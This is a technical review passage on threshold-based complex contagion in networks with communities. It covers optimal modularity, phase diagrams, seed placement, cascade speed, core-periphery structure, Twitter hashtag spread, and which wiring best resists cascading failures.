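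| Round | μ = 0.1: active neighbours | Chance of eight or more | A active afterwards | μ = 0.5: active neighbours | Chance of eight or more | A active afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30.6% | 0.25 | 50% | 17.0% | 0.013 | 35% |
| 2 | 45.2% | 0.75 | 84% | 18.0% | 0.018 | 35% |
| 3 | 75.4% | above 0.99 | 100% | 18.5% | 0.021 | 35% |

As μ rises from 0.1 to 0.5, the active share of an A node's neighbours falls from 30.6% to 17%, but its chance of activating in the first round falls about twentyfold. At μ = 0.1 a node has about six active neighbours on average, so reaching the eight it needs to activate is within the normal range of variation. Reaching eight is rare at μ = 0.5, where the average is between three and four. The few nodes that do activate there have little effect on the others, and the cascade stops with about 36% of A and 2% of B active.

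At μ = 0.1 the cascade fills A in three rounds but does not spread through B. A node in B then has only two active neighbours out of 20 on average, and the chance that it has the eight or more it needs to activate is 0.0004. About 27 of B's 65,528 nodes activate. They raise the active share of a B node's neighbours from 10% to 10.04%, which activates almost no other nodes, and the cascade ends with half the network active. Adding seeds in A doesn't change this, because A is already fully active.

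### The phase diagram

Nematzadeh and colleagues simulated the cascade 1,000 times at each setting, with a new network and new seeds in every run. They found three phases with sharp changes between them. Activation barely spreads in the first, fills only community A in the second, and fills both communities in the third.

With ρ0 = 0.10, activation barely spread at any μ. With ρ0 = 0.13, the cascade filled A when μ was small enough but never entered B, because at the values of μ where it could have spread to B, A had too few internal links for the seeds to fill it. With ρ0 = 0.17, the cascade filled only A at small μ, filled both communities at intermediate μ, and spread little at large μ. Adding seeds extended the intermediate range to larger μ. Once ρ0 was high enough to start a global cascade in a network without communities, the range had no upper limit, and the cascade covered the network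 at every μ that gave B enough links to A.

Solving the tree equations shows where the boundaries lie. The table gives the smallest seed share that fills A, with a tie not counted as activation:

| μ | Seeds needed to fill A, as a share of the network | Does B follow? |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10.9% | No |
| 0.10 | 12.5% | No |
| 0.2175 | 15.1% | Only just |
| 0.30 | 17.7% | Yes |
| 0.50 | 21.7% | Yes |

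The number of seeds needed to fill A rises steadily with μ, because each link that moves to the boundary replaces a neighbour who might be a seed with one who is not. The cascade spreads to B only above a critical μ. The minimum number of seeds that can activate the whole network is therefore the number needed to fill A at that μ. Nematzadeh and colleagues put this critical μ at about 0.2175. At ρ0 = 0.17, the same equations give a global cascade for μ between about 0.22 and 0.28.

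The exact critical μ depends on the rule for ties. Solving the tree equations with the strict rule gives 0.217, while counting ties as activation, as the published sums do, gives 0.208. The published value therefore seems to come from a calculation with the strict rule.

In the supplement, Nematzadeh and colleagues instead put the optimum at around 0.25. This is a looser description of a phase diagram for the same threshold and average degree, and 0.2175 is the better figure.

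### Why B falls when so few of its neighbours are active

When μ = 0.2175 and A is fully active, a node in B has on average 4.35 active neighbours out of 20. That is 22%, far below the 40% threshold, yet the cascade still fills B.

As in the model of Galstyan and Cohen, the cascade enters B through nodes that happen to have many neighbours in A, so B is not a blocking group. About 5% of nodes with 20 neighbours have the eight or more in A that they need to activate. The fraction of neighbours in A varies more among nodes with few neighbours, so about 15% of nodes with ten neighbours have the four they need, compared with 2% of nodes with 30 neighbours, which need twelve. These figures assume that a node activates when the active fraction of its neighbours exactly equals its threshold.

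Each node that activates in B then becomes an active neighbour for other nodes in B, and more than three quarters of its links lead to them. In the hand calculation with exactly 20 neighbours, the active share of B is 5% after the first round, then 12%, 25%, 64% and nearly 100%. The active share of a B node's neighbours rises from 22% at the start to 26% after the first round and 31% after the second, which is about the share that started the cascade in A at μ = 0.1.

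The tree equations predict a slower cascade because they leave out mutual reinforcement between nodes. In these equations, the cascade in B comes closest to stalling when about 6% of B's nodes are active. It stalls there if μ is just below the critical value and goes on to fill B if μ is just above it.

The critical μ also has a simpler interpretation. If A is fully active, each neighbour of a node in B is active from the outset with probability μ, because that is the chance that it lies in A. In a random network without communities, each neighbour is active from the outset with probability ρ0, because that is the chance that it is a seed. The two cases lead to the same equation:

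s = μ + (1 − μ)G(s) for B, and s = ρ0 + (1 − ρ0)G(s) for the network without communities

Here s is the probability that a neighbour is active, and G(s) is the probability that an initially inactive node activates as a result. The critical share of cross-links therefore equals the critical share of seeds in a network without communities, which is 21.7% here. Singh, Sreenivasan and colleagues (2013), in *Threshold-limited spreading in social networks with multiple initiators*, found that networks with a uniform threshold have a critical seed share, however high the threshold is.

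This also explains why the lower limit of the global phase hardly depends on the number of seeds. Once A is full, B's nodes face the same conditions whether 16% or 20% of the network started active. The choice of seeds within A doesn't affect this limit either. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* finds that placing seeds on the best-connected nodes instead of at random fills the first module from fewer seeds but doesn't change the share of cross-links that the cascade needs to reach the second. The paper proves this for modules with the same degree distribution. In simulations of modules with different distributions, the critical share depends mainly on the degrees in the module that the cascade is entering.

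### What "optimal" means here

Total failure takes the smallest shock at μ ≈ 0.22, so this optimum for the cascade is the worst choice for someone who wants to stop a failure that starts in A from reaching the whole network.

Moving away from the optimum in either direction gives some protection, but which direction is safer depends on the expected size of the shock. With fewer links between the communities, the failure can't leave A, but a smaller shock is enough to spread through A. With more links, a small shock dies out, but a large one spreads through the whole network. If 13% of the nodes fail at the start, all in A, the failure spreads through A at μ = 0.1 and hardly spreads at all at μ = 0.3. If 20% fail, it still spreads only through A at μ = 0.1, but it spreads through both communities at μ = 0.3.

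At the optimum, a global cascade needs about 15.1% of the nodes as seeds, or 19,800, compared with 21.7%, or 28,500, without communities. Only part of this saving comes from the communities themselves. The rest comes from putting all the seeds in one community, A, which gives A's nodes twice as many seed neighbours as they would have if the seeds were scattered. If every community has the same number of seeds, μ makes no difference, according to *Optimal modularity in complex contagion* (Nematzadeh, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2018).

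The result also depends on the total number of links being fixed. In the model, a new link between communities always replaces a link inside one. If planners added cross-links without removing internal ones, a node in A would keep its neighbours in A, but each new neighbour in B would still raise the number of active neighbours it needs. The cross-links would therefore still hinder the cascade in A, but less than they do in the model.

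The optimum refers to the number of seeds needed, not the speed of the cascade. Peng and colleagues found that the fastest global cascade occurs at a μ inside the range that allows global cascades.

Nematzadeh and colleagues suggest that their result offers insight into the faster spread that Centola observed in clustered networks. His experiment only loosely resembles their model, because his lattices had no separate communities and only one seed each, while the optimum in the model takes thousands of seeds inside one community. A closer match to the model would be a behaviour or failure that reaches many members of one group at about the same time, such as a fault in a component that only that group uses.

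Simple contagion has no such optimum, because μ doesn't affect whether it can start in two communities with equal growth factors. *Emergence of simple and complex contagion dynamics from weighted belief networks* (2023) models people who hold systems of connected beliefs. It finds an optimal modularity, with the same three phases, when the model behaves as a complex contagion, and argues mathematically that simple contagion has none.

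### How well the optimum survives other settings

Nematzadeh and colleagues repeated their calculations with other network sizes, average degrees, thresholds and community structures. The three phases appeared in all the network sizes they simulated and in the dense, highly clustered network of 1,024 nodes. The result for that network comes from simulation because the tree assumption fails badly there.

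Curato and Lillo (2016), in *Optimal information diffusion in stochastic block models*, repeated the main case independently. They used 1,000 nodes with a mean degree of 20, a threshold of 0.4, seeds on 34% of A and 100 networks at each setting. As the links between the communities increased, the cascade again filled A only, then both communities, and then neither. Results varied strongly from run to run only near the boundaries between phases, and networks of 10,000 nodes gave much the same results. As in the original study, the tree equations fitted well and the mean-field equations predicted too many global cascades. They mainly studied communities that differ in density, where the symmetric arrangement no longer needs the fewest seeds.

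Melnik and colleagues independently observed a similar effect, as Nematzadeh and colleagues acknowledge. Peng and colleagues found an intermediate range on networks of 100,000 nodes with a lower mean degree of 10, a threshold of 0.35 and 10% of nodes as seeds. Global cascades in these networks began at μ = 0.13.

The optimum moves to larger μ as the average degree rises. The active share of a node's neighbours varies less when it has many of them, so fewer nodes in B reach the threshold by chance, and B needs more links to A. In the limit of very many neighbours, every node has almost exactly the average share of active neighbours, and the conditions for a global cascade become simple:

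- The seeds fill A if (1 − μ) · 2ρ0 > θ.
- A full A fills B if μ > θ.

A cascade needs the fewest seeds when μ is just above θ, and the seeds then make up θ / (2(1 − θ)) of the network. For θ = 0.4 this is 33%, compared with 40% in a network without communities. That is about 17% fewer seeds in the limit of many neighbours, and the reduction is about 30% with 20 neighbours. The optimum therefore matters more in sparser networks, where chance variation is greater.

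More communities make global cascades harder. If μ is the share of links that leave a community and d is the number of communities, a node in any other community has a share μ/(d − 1) of its neighbours in the seeded one. With five communities and μ = 0.4, that is 10%. In the limit of many neighbours, the seeded community can stay fully active only if 1 − μ exceeds the threshold θ, and the others can activate only if μ/(d − 1) > θ. Both conditions can hold only if θ < 1/d, which is 0.5 for two communities and 0.1 for ten. Chance variation loosens these limits at realistic degrees, but Nematzadeh and colleagues also report that more communities require a lower threshold for the cascade to cover the network.

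Their calculations with more than two communities still showed an optimum, but in the 2018 chapter they varied the threshold and the average degree between diagrams to make it clearly visible. The diagrams therefore show that an optimum exists for suitable thresholds at each number of communities, but not that it persists when a network with a fixed threshold is split into more and more parts.

The tests that come closest to real social networks use LFR benchmark graphs, which Lancichinetti, Fortunato and Radicchi designed to test community detection methods. Node degrees and community sizes in these graphs both follow power laws, so there are a few very large communities and many small ones. Nematzadeh and colleagues found the same qualitative pattern in LFR graphs with 25,000 nodes, a mean degree of 10, a maximum degree of 30 and a threshold of 0.3. However, these graphs are generated and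 lack many features of real networks.

### Wiring that links opposites, and thresholds above one half

The number of seeds needed for a global cascade rises with μ until about 0.45 and then falls, but it is lowest at the modular optimum. When μ exceeds 1/2, nodes have more neighbours in the other community than in their own. The seeds in A then activate nodes in B, which activate more nodes in A, and so on until the cascade covers both communities. At μ = 1 the network is bipartite, so all the neighbours of a node in B are in A, and 34% of them are seeds when ρ0 = 0.17. Curato and Lillo also found global cascades in almost bipartite networks and believed theirs was the first report of them, but the supplement by Nematzadeh and colleagues describes them too.

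Intermediate modularity was optimal across a wide range of thresholds, up to about 0.5. At higher thresholds, a cascade can spread through both communities only by alternating between them. In simulations with θ = 0.6, 8,192 nodes and a mean degree of 20, a cascade started only when the seed share was large and μ was close to 0 or 1. When μ was close to 0, the cascade filled A and stopped, while close to 1 it alternated between the communities and spread through both. At these high thresholds, a larger μ let a global cascade start from fewer seeds.

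The conditions for networks whose nodes have many neighbours show why the change comes near θ = 1/2. Links within A can keep the cascade going there only if 1 − μ is above θ, and A can activate B only if μ is above θ. These two shares add up to one, so they can't both exceed θ when θ is above 1/2, and any division strong enough for the cascade to grow in A is too strong for it to enter B.

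## How the optimum moves with seeds, speed and community shape

The optimum near μ = 0.22 applies to two equally dense communities with all the seeds placed at random in one of them. It minimises the number of seeds needed, not the time the cascade takes. Later studies changed these conditions one at a time. There is usually still an intermediate optimum, but at a different μ, and with scattered seeds it exists for a different reason.

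### Seeds scattered over many communities

In their 2018 chapter, Nematzadeh and colleagues scattered seeds at random over 25,600 nodes in 160 communities of 160 nodes each, instead of starting them all in one community. An intermediate range of μ still produced the largest cascades.

That range depends on random differences in how many seeds each community gets. When every community has the same share of seeds, μ makes no difference, because a node's neighbours are equally likely to be active inside and outside its community. When the shares differ, communities with more seeds can become active first and help activate the others.

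A rough calculation shows how often chance gives a community enough seeds to fill on its own. At the original threshold of 0.4 and mean degree of 20, a network without communities needs 21.7% of its nodes as seeds. If only 19% of nodes are seeded at random, a community of 160 nodes gets 30 seeds on average, with a standard deviation of five. It needs about 35 to fill on its own, and about a fifth of the communities get that many. The others have seeds on about 18% of their nodes.

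Now suppose that a share φ of the communities is full and that each of the others has a seed share ρ. A neighbour of a node in one of these others lies in a full community with probability μφ. By the argument that equated cross-links with seeds in the two-community case, the unfilled communities behave like a network without communities whose seed share is

ρ + μφ(1 − ρ)

With ρ = 0.18 and φ = 0.2, this is 19.6% at μ = 0.1, below the 21.7% needed, and 22.9% at μ = 0.3, above it. The crossover is near μ = 0.23. If μ is much larger, the well-seeded communities have most of their neighbours elsewhere, where seeds are scarcer, so fewer of them fill. These numbers are rough because the tree calculation behind the 21.7% is unreliable for communities as small as 160 nodes.

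The same reasoning implies that the optimum fades as communities grow. When seeds are scattered at random, the seed share in a community of 16,000 nodes averages 19% with a standard deviation of only 0.3 percentage points, so almost no community reaches 21.7% by chance. With scattered seeds, modularity therefore helps a cascade only if the communities are small or differ in some other way, such as in their degrees.

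Nematzadeh and colleagues also controlled the unevenness directly by drawing each community's seed share from a Beta distribution, which ranges from 0 to 1, and varying its standard deviation while keeping the mean at 19%. Cascades were largest at intermediate values of both the standard deviation and μ. When the standard deviation is small, no community has enough seeds to start. When it is large, a few communities fill, but the rest have so few seeds that the cascade never reaches them. At the extreme, 19% of the communities consist entirely of seeds and the others have none. The formula then gives the others a seed share of 0.19μ, which stays below 21.7% at every μ.

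They compare this with the work of the sociologist Mark Granovetter, who introduced the threshold model in a 1978 study. He found that two crowds with the same average threshold can have different outcomes if their thresholds are spread differently, because enough easily moved people have to act before those who are harder to move will join. A community that activates all at once acts like one large node, with a threshold that depends on how many seeds it contains.

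### Seeds on the best-connected nodes

Someone who can choose the seeds would probably pick well-connected nodes. *Degree-targeted cascades in modular, degree-heterogeneous networks* compares placing seeds at random in one of two modules with placing them on that module's best-connected nodes. The threshold is again 0.4 and the mean degree 20. The degrees follow a mixture of a Poisson distribution, in which most nodes have close to the average number of links, and a power law, in which a few hubs have very many.

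Well-connected seeds are more effective because each one touches more nodes. With Poisson degrees, the best-connected 28% of a module's nodes have about 36% of its link ends. If they are the seeds, a random link inside the module leads to a seed with a probability of about 36% instead of 28%. Hubs widen this gap. As the degrees became more uneven, the networks became more resistant to random seeds and less resistant to targeted ones.

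In one test on 500,000 nodes in a ring of four modules, 1% of the nodes in the first module were seeds and the threshold was 0.21. Random seeds activated almost no other nodes, but the same number of seeds on the best-connected nodes started a global cascade.

The optimum survives this change and stays at the same μ, because the choice of seeds within a module doesn't affect the critical share of cross-links. The proof rests on two properties of threshold cascades:

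1. Activating more nodes at the start never leaves fewer active at the end. If a full module A can't activate module B, then no choice of seeds within A can, since every such choice starts with at most all of A.
2. If the modules have the same degree distribution and fewer than half the links run between them, A is always at least as active as B. The cascade therefore can't fill B without filling A as well.

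Whether B fills therefore depends only on whether a full A can activate it. When more than half the links run between the modules, the second property fails and the alternating cascades described earlier become possible.

### What the entered module contributes

The critical share of cross-links lay between 0.20 and 0.26 when the two modules had the same degree distribution, and it rose as the degrees became more uneven. When the distributions differed, it was about 0.23 for a cascade spreading from a module with Poisson degrees to one with power-law degrees, and about 0.19 in the other direction. Hubs probably make a module harder to enter because many of its links lead to them, and a hub's share of neighbours in the other module is usually close to the average.

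The simulated critical shares differed systematically from those given by the tree calculation. The paper attributes this to short loops, which the tree calculation leaves out, and predicts that real networks will need fewer cross-links than the theory implies.

How evenly the cross-links are distributed among nodes also matters. Melnik and colleagues found, independently of Nematzadeh and colleagues, that cascades switch on and off as μ changes. They used LFR networks, in which a node with k neighbours has very close to μk of them outside its community. With purely random wiring, this number varies from node to node, and a cascade enters B through the nodes that have unusually many neighbours in A. If every node in the two-community network had exactly a share μ of its neighbours in the other community, B would be a blocking group until μ reached the threshold, and the critical μ would rise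 from about 0.22 to 0.4. Spreading the same number of cross-links evenly over a module's members therefore protects the module better against cascades.

Melnik and colleagues' theory, which assumes random variation, only roughly matched their simulations on LFR networks. It matched simulations very well on networks with the same degrees and modules but random cross-links. They also mention the networks' finite size as a reason for the LFR mismatch.

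With more than two modules, the way they are connected also matters. The study of targeted seeds tested rings of three to ten modules, each with 12,500 nodes and power-law degrees, in which every module sent a share μ of its links to each of its two neighbours. The seeded module therefore gives up two links for each one that a given neighbour gains. Only seeds on the best-connected nodes activated the whole ring, and only when μ was at least about 0.25, the point at which half of each module's links leave it. Random seeds activated at most the first module and very few nodes elsewhere. The limit on μ was also less sharp than with two modules, so the paper concludes that something besides the cross-links restricts the cascade in a ring.

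### The fastest cascade

The speed of a cascade also matters when a behaviour must spread before a deadline or operators need time to respond to a failure. In the main setting of Peng and colleagues, global cascades begin at μ = 0.13, but the fastest came at μ = 0.17. They measured speed as the share of nodes that activate after the start, divided by the time until activation stops. At each step, a randomly chosen 1% of the nodes updated.

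The time lag between the two communities explains most of the pattern:

| μ | Seeded community | Other community |
|---|---|---|
| 0.13 | Finishes soonest | Barely starts before the first has finished, and takes longest |
| 0.17 | Takes slightly longer | Follows after a much shorter lag |
| 0.21 | Slows down markedly | Finishes at almost the same time as the first |

The cascade takes longer overall at μ = 0.21 than at μ = 0.17, even though the lag almost disappears at 0.21. The lag shrinks there only because the seeded community has become the slow one. At the fastest setting, both communities spread at close to, but below, their maximum speeds.

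The 2018 chapter by Nematzadeh and colleagues shows the same slowdown at both ends of the global range. On networks of 8,192 nodes with a mean degree of 20, a threshold of 0.4 and 17% of nodes as seeds, cascades reached the same final size throughout the range, but they took longest at its edges and were fastest near the middle.

The peaks occur because a cascade nearly stalls close to a boundary. Let x be the distance of the active share from the point where the cascade is slowest. Near that point, each round adds roughly ε + cx², where c is a constant and ε is the growth per round at the slowest point. As μ approaches the boundary, ε shrinks in proportion to μ's distance from it. The number of rounds needed to get past the slowest point is the integral of 1/(ε + cx²), which is about π/√(cε), so bringing μ four times closer to the boundary doubles the delay. The near-stall happens in the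 community without seeds at the lower boundary and in the seeded community at the upper one.

With enough seeds, the range has no upper limit, and the cascade can spread fastest in a network without communities. This happened in Peng and colleagues' main network when 20% of the nodes were seeds, because adding cross-links then only sped up the spread in the other community.

The best μ also depends on how much of the network the cascade must reach. A campaign, for example, may need signatures from only part of a population before a deadline. With 10% of the nodes as seeds, the cascade reached 15% of the network fastest when the communities were completely separate (μ = 0), but reached 99% fastest at μ = 0.17. The larger target required more links between communities because the seeded community alone did not have enough nodes. With 30% of the nodes as seeds, weak communities were usually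 best for both small and large targets.

Near the lower edge of the global range, the second community falls late, which leaves time to disconnect that community and contain the failure. But the first community falls sooner than it does at higher μ, which leaves less time to save it.

Peng and colleagues also ran the model on real networks. The main one had 81,306 Twitter users and 1.3 million links. They found 70 communities in it with the Louvain algorithm, a standard community detection method, and then changed the modularity by swapping the ends of links. One kind of swap turned two links inside different communities into two links between them, and the other did the reverse. They made about 650,000 swaps, enough to rewire each link once on average. They used a threshold of 0.3 and chose the seeds at random from the whole network.

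An intermediate modularity again gave the fastest global cascades, both on this network and on LFR networks of 25,000 nodes, but the optimal modularity differed between the two. Seeding 10% of the nodes was enough for a global cascade on the LFR networks over a wide range of modularity, but on the Twitter network it reached at most about 65% of users. With many seeds, the cascade was fast at every modularity, and the optimal value fluctuated. Across these and six other real networks, more seeds generally shifted the optimum towards weaker communities.

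This test uses a real network but simulated behaviour, with the same threshold for every user. The swaps keep every user's number of links but probably break up most of the triangles, so the original Twitter network differs from the rewired versions in more than modularity. Separating the two effects would require a method that changes the communities but preserves the triangles.

### When one community is denser than the other

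Curato and Lillo kept the two communities equal in size and fixed the mean degree at 20, but allowed any division of links within and between them, which gives four kinds of structure. A modular network has more links inside each community than between them. A core-periphery network has a dense group linked to a sparser one whose members have few links among themselves, and it counts as two kinds because the seeds can lie in either group. A disassortative network has most of its links between the groups.

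With seeds on 34% of community A and a threshold of 0.4, the networks that allowed a global cascade formed one irregular region that included modular networks, core-periphery networks with the seeds in the core, and disassortative networks. No single structure is therefore best when the number of seeds is fixed at this level.

They then looked for the structure that needs the fewest seeds. It was modular, but very close to core-periphery, with the seeds in the dense group. Converting their link densities into numbers of neighbours makes it easier to compare with the symmetric optimum:

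| | Equal densities, μ ≈ 0.22 | Fewest seeds at any densities |
|---|---|---|
| Neighbours of a node in A | 16 in A, 4 in B | 28 to 34 in A, 2 in B |
| Neighbours of a node in B | 16 in B, 4 in A | 8 to 2 in B, 2 in A |
| Seeds, as a share of A | 30% | 26% |
| Seeds, as a share of the network | 15% | 13% |

Because the total is fixed, nodes in B have fewer neighbours in B when nodes in A have more in A. When nodes in A have 34 neighbours in A, nodes in B have only two in B, which is the boundary with core-periphery networks.

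Unequal density reduces the number of seeds needed because the same number of cross-links is a different share of a node's links in each community. In A, two links to B are only about 6% of a node's links, so A loses little reinforcement. In B, two links to A are between a fifth and a half of a node's links, so a fully active A easily activates the node. In the symmetric network both communities must have the same share of cross-links, and the 22% that B needs also slows the cascade in A. The saving has a limit, because moving links from B to A gives nodes in A more neighbours, which makes them less likely to reach the threshold by chance.

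The exact position of this optimum is uncertain. Curato and Lillo used networks of 1,000 nodes and measured the critical seed share to the nearest percentage point, and several structures tied at that precision. The link densities they reported are multiples of four, and the best cross-density is four, the lowest nonzero value. A finer search might find a slightly better structure with fewer cross-links. The general direction of the result is more reliable, because the tree calculation agreed well with the simulations.

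When the cascade is a failure, this structure is worse than the symmetric optimum. A fault that disables 13% of the system, all in the core, can make the whole system fail, even though only a tenth of the links cross the boundary. An engineer who counted only the cross-links would think the system was well separated.

Seeds in the sparse group had the opposite result. At a threshold of 0.4, with 34% of the sparse group as seeds, the dense group always stayed inactive. For example, if each node in the sparse group has four neighbours in its own group and eight in the dense one, an average of only 1.4 of its 12 neighbours are seeds, and it needs at least five active neighbours to activate. Even if the whole sparse group did activate, each node in the dense group would have eight active neighbours out of 28, or 29%, which is below the threshold. Curato and Lillo found the highest critical seed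 shares in networks of this kind. They also found that a cascade can spread from the sparse group if the threshold is low enough, such as 0.2.

### Cascades that start in the periphery

Nie and colleagues study this last case with a threshold of 0.18 and a single seed in the periphery. Their networks have 100,000 nodes and 500,000 links. A fifth of the links run between the core and the periphery (μ = 0.2), and a share α of the rest lies inside the core. Raising α makes the core denser and the periphery sparser.

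When the core contained 5% of the nodes, global cascades occurred only if α was between about 0.51 and 0.85. Within that range, the cascade changed character at about 0.76. The average numbers of neighbours at these three points help to explain why:

| α | A core node's neighbours | A periphery node's neighbours | What happens at this point |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 82 in the core, 20 in the periphery | 4.1 in the periphery, 1.1 in the core | Global cascades become possible |
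| 0.76 | 122 in the core, 20 in the periphery | 2.0 in the periphery, 1.1 in the core | The core stops joining the cascade |
| 0.85 | 136 in the core, 20 in the periphery | 1.3 in the periphery, 1.1 in the core | Global cascades stop |

At a threshold of 0.18, one active neighbour is enough for a node with up to five neighbours. Core nodes have far more, so a cascade from a single seed has to start in the periphery. If z_in is the average number of a periphery node's neighbours that are also in the periphery, the general condition for a cascade that Nie and colleagues derive then reduces to

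z_in · P(K ≤ 3) > 1

where K follows a Poisson distribution whose mean is the periphery node's total number of neighbours, including those in the core. The first factor measures how many nodes the cascade can reach, and the second falls as nodes gain neighbours and become harder to activate. The left side is 0.99 at α = 0.51, 1.27 at 0.76 and 1.01 at 0.85. At the lower end the periphery has plenty of links, but too many of its nodes have more than five. At the upper end its nodes are easy to activate, but they have too few links to one another.

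The core also hinders the cascade at the upper end of the α range. Global cascades stop at α = 0.85, although the periphery would stay connected up to 0.88. Each periphery node has about one neighbour in the core. While the core is inactive, that neighbour only raises the number of active neighbours the node needs.

The change at 0.76 occurs because the core is hard to activate. A core node there has about 142 neighbours and needs 26 of them to be active, but on average only 20 are in the periphery, so even a fully active periphery would leave the average core node six short. As in the two-community model, the cascade has to enter through nodes with more outside neighbours than average, here core nodes with more neighbours in the periphery. By this point it also needs a large part of the periphery to be active.

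When α is between 0.76 and 0.85, the cascade therefore spreads through the connected part of the periphery and leaves the core largely inactive. Its final size shrinks smoothly to zero as α rises, because the connected part shrinks. Just below 0.76, the cascade first fills much of the periphery and, after a delay, activates the core. The core then activates periphery nodes that are linked to it but cut off from the rest of the periphery, so the final size jumps.

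The two stages depend on the core being small and dense. When the core had 40% of the nodes, the same number of links was spread over more core nodes, so a few active neighbours were enough to activate each one, and the core activated along with the periphery in a single jump. With a core of 28%, the second transition was a small jump instead of a smooth decline. With a core of 20%, there were two transitions when few links joined the core to the periphery, but only one when there were more. Even more of these links stopped the cascade, because they left the periphery too sparse and the core too hard to activate.

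Larger seed fractions of 0.1% and 0.5% widened the range in which global cascades occurred and preserved the two-stage pattern. But the small jump at a core size of 28% disappeared, so it seems to depend on starting from very few seeds. The reported sizes are averages over only the runs in which the cascade reached more than 20% of the network, so they measure how far a successful cascade spreads but not how often a single seed starts one.

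Curato and Lillo's result is consistent with this one because the thresholds differ. At a threshold of 0.4, a few seeds in a sparse group can't start a cascade, and the dense group blocks cascades. At 0.18, a small cascade can start in the sparse group, and the dense group determines whether it stays there. A system with a robust centre may therefore lose most of its outer nodes while the centre survives, then lose the centre too after a small change in how its links are distributed.

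### Hashtags on Twitter

All these results come from models, and even the tests on real networks simulate the spread. In *Virality Prediction and Community Structure in Social Networks*, Weng, Menczer and Ahn (2013) studied actual spread on Twitter. They treated each hashtag as a meme, a piece of information that people pass on, and measured how concentrated its use was in particular communities. Most memes stayed largely within a few communities, as expected of a complex contagion. A small number spread across many communities, as a disease would, and these became the most popular. A meme's early concentration helped to predict its later popularity.

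Nematzadeh and colleagues (2014) suggest that optimal modularity may help explain this link between communities and viral memes. The Twitter data support one part of the model, that spread often stops at the edge of a community, but they don't test the optimum. Testing it would require comparing networks with different shares of cross-links, or at least knowing how many people started each hashtag and how many contacts others needed before they used it.

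Even the evidence for trapping is ambiguous. Weng and colleagues write that a meme might stay in a community because few links lead out of it, because its members reinforce one another, or because they have similar tastes (homophily). People who share a language use the same hashtags whether or not their friends persuade them. Weng and colleagues include homophily in their definition of complex contagion and say that it is difficult to separate from social influence. A hashtag's concentration within communities is therefore not evidence of a threshold, for the same reason that pooled adoption curves can suggest reinforcement where there is none.

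The viral memes fit the two-community model less well. In that model, a cascade begins by filling the seeded community whether it will stop at the boundary or cover the network, so early concentration should be a poor predictor of final size. On Twitter, however, the memes that became popular tended to cross communities early. This suggests that most viral hashtags either spread by simple contagion or started in several communities at once, instead of building up in one and then breaking out. The model may still describe more demanding behaviours, which people want to see several others adopt first, but hashtags take too little effort to be good examples.

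## Modular wiring as protection: graph theory, power grids and an ecological experiment

An engineer or a bank regulator usually wants to keep a cascade small, and may be able to choose the wiring. The optimum in the two-community model is the wiring to avoid when a failure starts inside one community, but failures can start anywhere. Blume, Easley, Kleinberg and colleagues (2011) therefore asked which wiring keeps the chance of failure lowest for every node, in *Which Networks Are Least Susceptible to Cascading Failures?*

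### Two links per node

In their model, each node draws its threshold at random from the same distribution, independently of the others. A node fails once its number of failed neighbours reaches its threshold. A node with threshold zero fails on its own, and a node whose threshold exceeds its number of links never fails. The risk of a network is the highest failure probability of any of its nodes, so a designer can't lower the risk by protecting most nodes at the expense of a few.

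If every node has two links, the only connected networks are rings and an endless path. Blume and colleagues proved that the safest network is always either the smallest ring, a triangle, or the endless path. Choosing triangles splits the population into isolated groups of three.

Let t_0, t_1 and t_2 be the shares of nodes with thresholds zero, one and two. On the path, let q be the chance that a node's neighbour on one side fails without any help from the node itself. The neighbour does so if its threshold is zero, or if its threshold is one and the next node along has failed:

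q = t_0 + t_1·q, so q = t_0/(1 − t_1)

A node with threshold one then fails with probability 1 − (1 − q)², because the failure of either neighbour is enough. A node with threshold two fails with probability q², because both neighbours must fail.

In a triangle, a node with threshold one fails if at least one of the other two fails on its own, which has probability 1 − (1 − t_0)². A node with threshold two fails if both others fail on their own, or if one does and brings down the other. This has probability t_0² + 2t_0·t_1.

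The table compares two threshold distributions. In both, 10% of nodes fail on their own and no node is immune.

| Probability of failure | Path, t_1 = 0.5 | Triangle, t_1 = 0.5 | Path, t_1 = 0.2 | Triangle, t_1 = 0.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Node with threshold one | 0.36 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.19 |
| Node with threshold two | 0.04 | 0.11 | 0.02 | 0.05 |
| Any node | 0.296 | 0.239 | 0.158 | 0.173 |

The triangle protects nodes with threshold one, because only two other nodes can ever cause them to fail, whereas on the path a failure can spread to them from far away. But it exposes nodes with threshold two, because their two neighbours are linked and can cause each other to fail. The triangle is therefore safer when many nodes have threshold one, and the path is safer when most have threshold two. With 10% of nodes failing on their own, the two networks are equally safe when t_1 is about 0.34.

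In general, isolated triangles are safer when 2t_1·t_2 > (2 − q − t_0)(t_2 − t_1). This always holds if at least as many nodes have threshold one as have threshold two, as under simple contagion.

Which wiring is safer also depends on how many nodes fail initially. If 30% of nodes have threshold one and 45% have threshold two, the path is safer when fewer than about 8% of nodes fail on their own, and the triangle is safer above that. A designer therefore needs to know how often nodes fail on their own as well as how they respond to failed neighbours.

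### Three links per node

Blume and colleagues could not completely solve the problem for networks with three links per node, but they could compare networks for some threshold distributions by expanding the failure probabilities as power series. At least three networks are each safest for some distribution, and one of them is neither a clique nor a tree.

A simpler calculation shows how an intermediate network can win. If initial failures are very rare and all nodes are in equivalent positions, a node's risk is proportional to the average number of nodes that a single initial failure brings down, counting the first. Three networks with three links per node are easy to compare:

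- In an isolated clique of four, the average is 1 + 3[t_1 + t_2(2t_1 − t_1²) + t_3(t_1² + 2t_1·t_2)], where t_3 is the share of nodes with threshold three.
- In an endless tree, it is (1 + t_1)/(1 − 2t_1), as long as t_1 is below one half.
- In a tree of triangles, each node belongs to one triangle and has one link leading out of it. One failed node brings down m = 2t_1(1 + t_2) of the other two members of its triangle on average. Following the outside links as well gives (1 + t_1)(1 + m)/(1 − t_1·m).

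Suppose that 10% of nodes have threshold one and that the rest have threshold two or three:

| Share with threshold two | Clique of four | Tree of triangles | Tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.327 | 1.347 | 1.375 |
| 5% | 1.380 | 1.360 | 1.375 |
| 30% | 1.597 | 1.423 | 1.375 |

Of these three, the clique is safest when fewer than about 2.5% of nodes have threshold two, the tree of triangles between about 2.5% and 11%, and the tree above 11%. The clique's isolation is a perfect barrier in the sense of the cohesion theorem, so it limits the damage to four nodes. But isolation does not protect against failures that start inside the group, and the clique gives its members the most ways to make each other fail.

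Triangles can make a failure larger here, even though they never help a cascade become global when nodes have three neighbours. At t_1 = 0.1, far below the 0.5 required for global cascades, every cascade stays small on all three networks, so the only thing left to compare is how many nodes fail.

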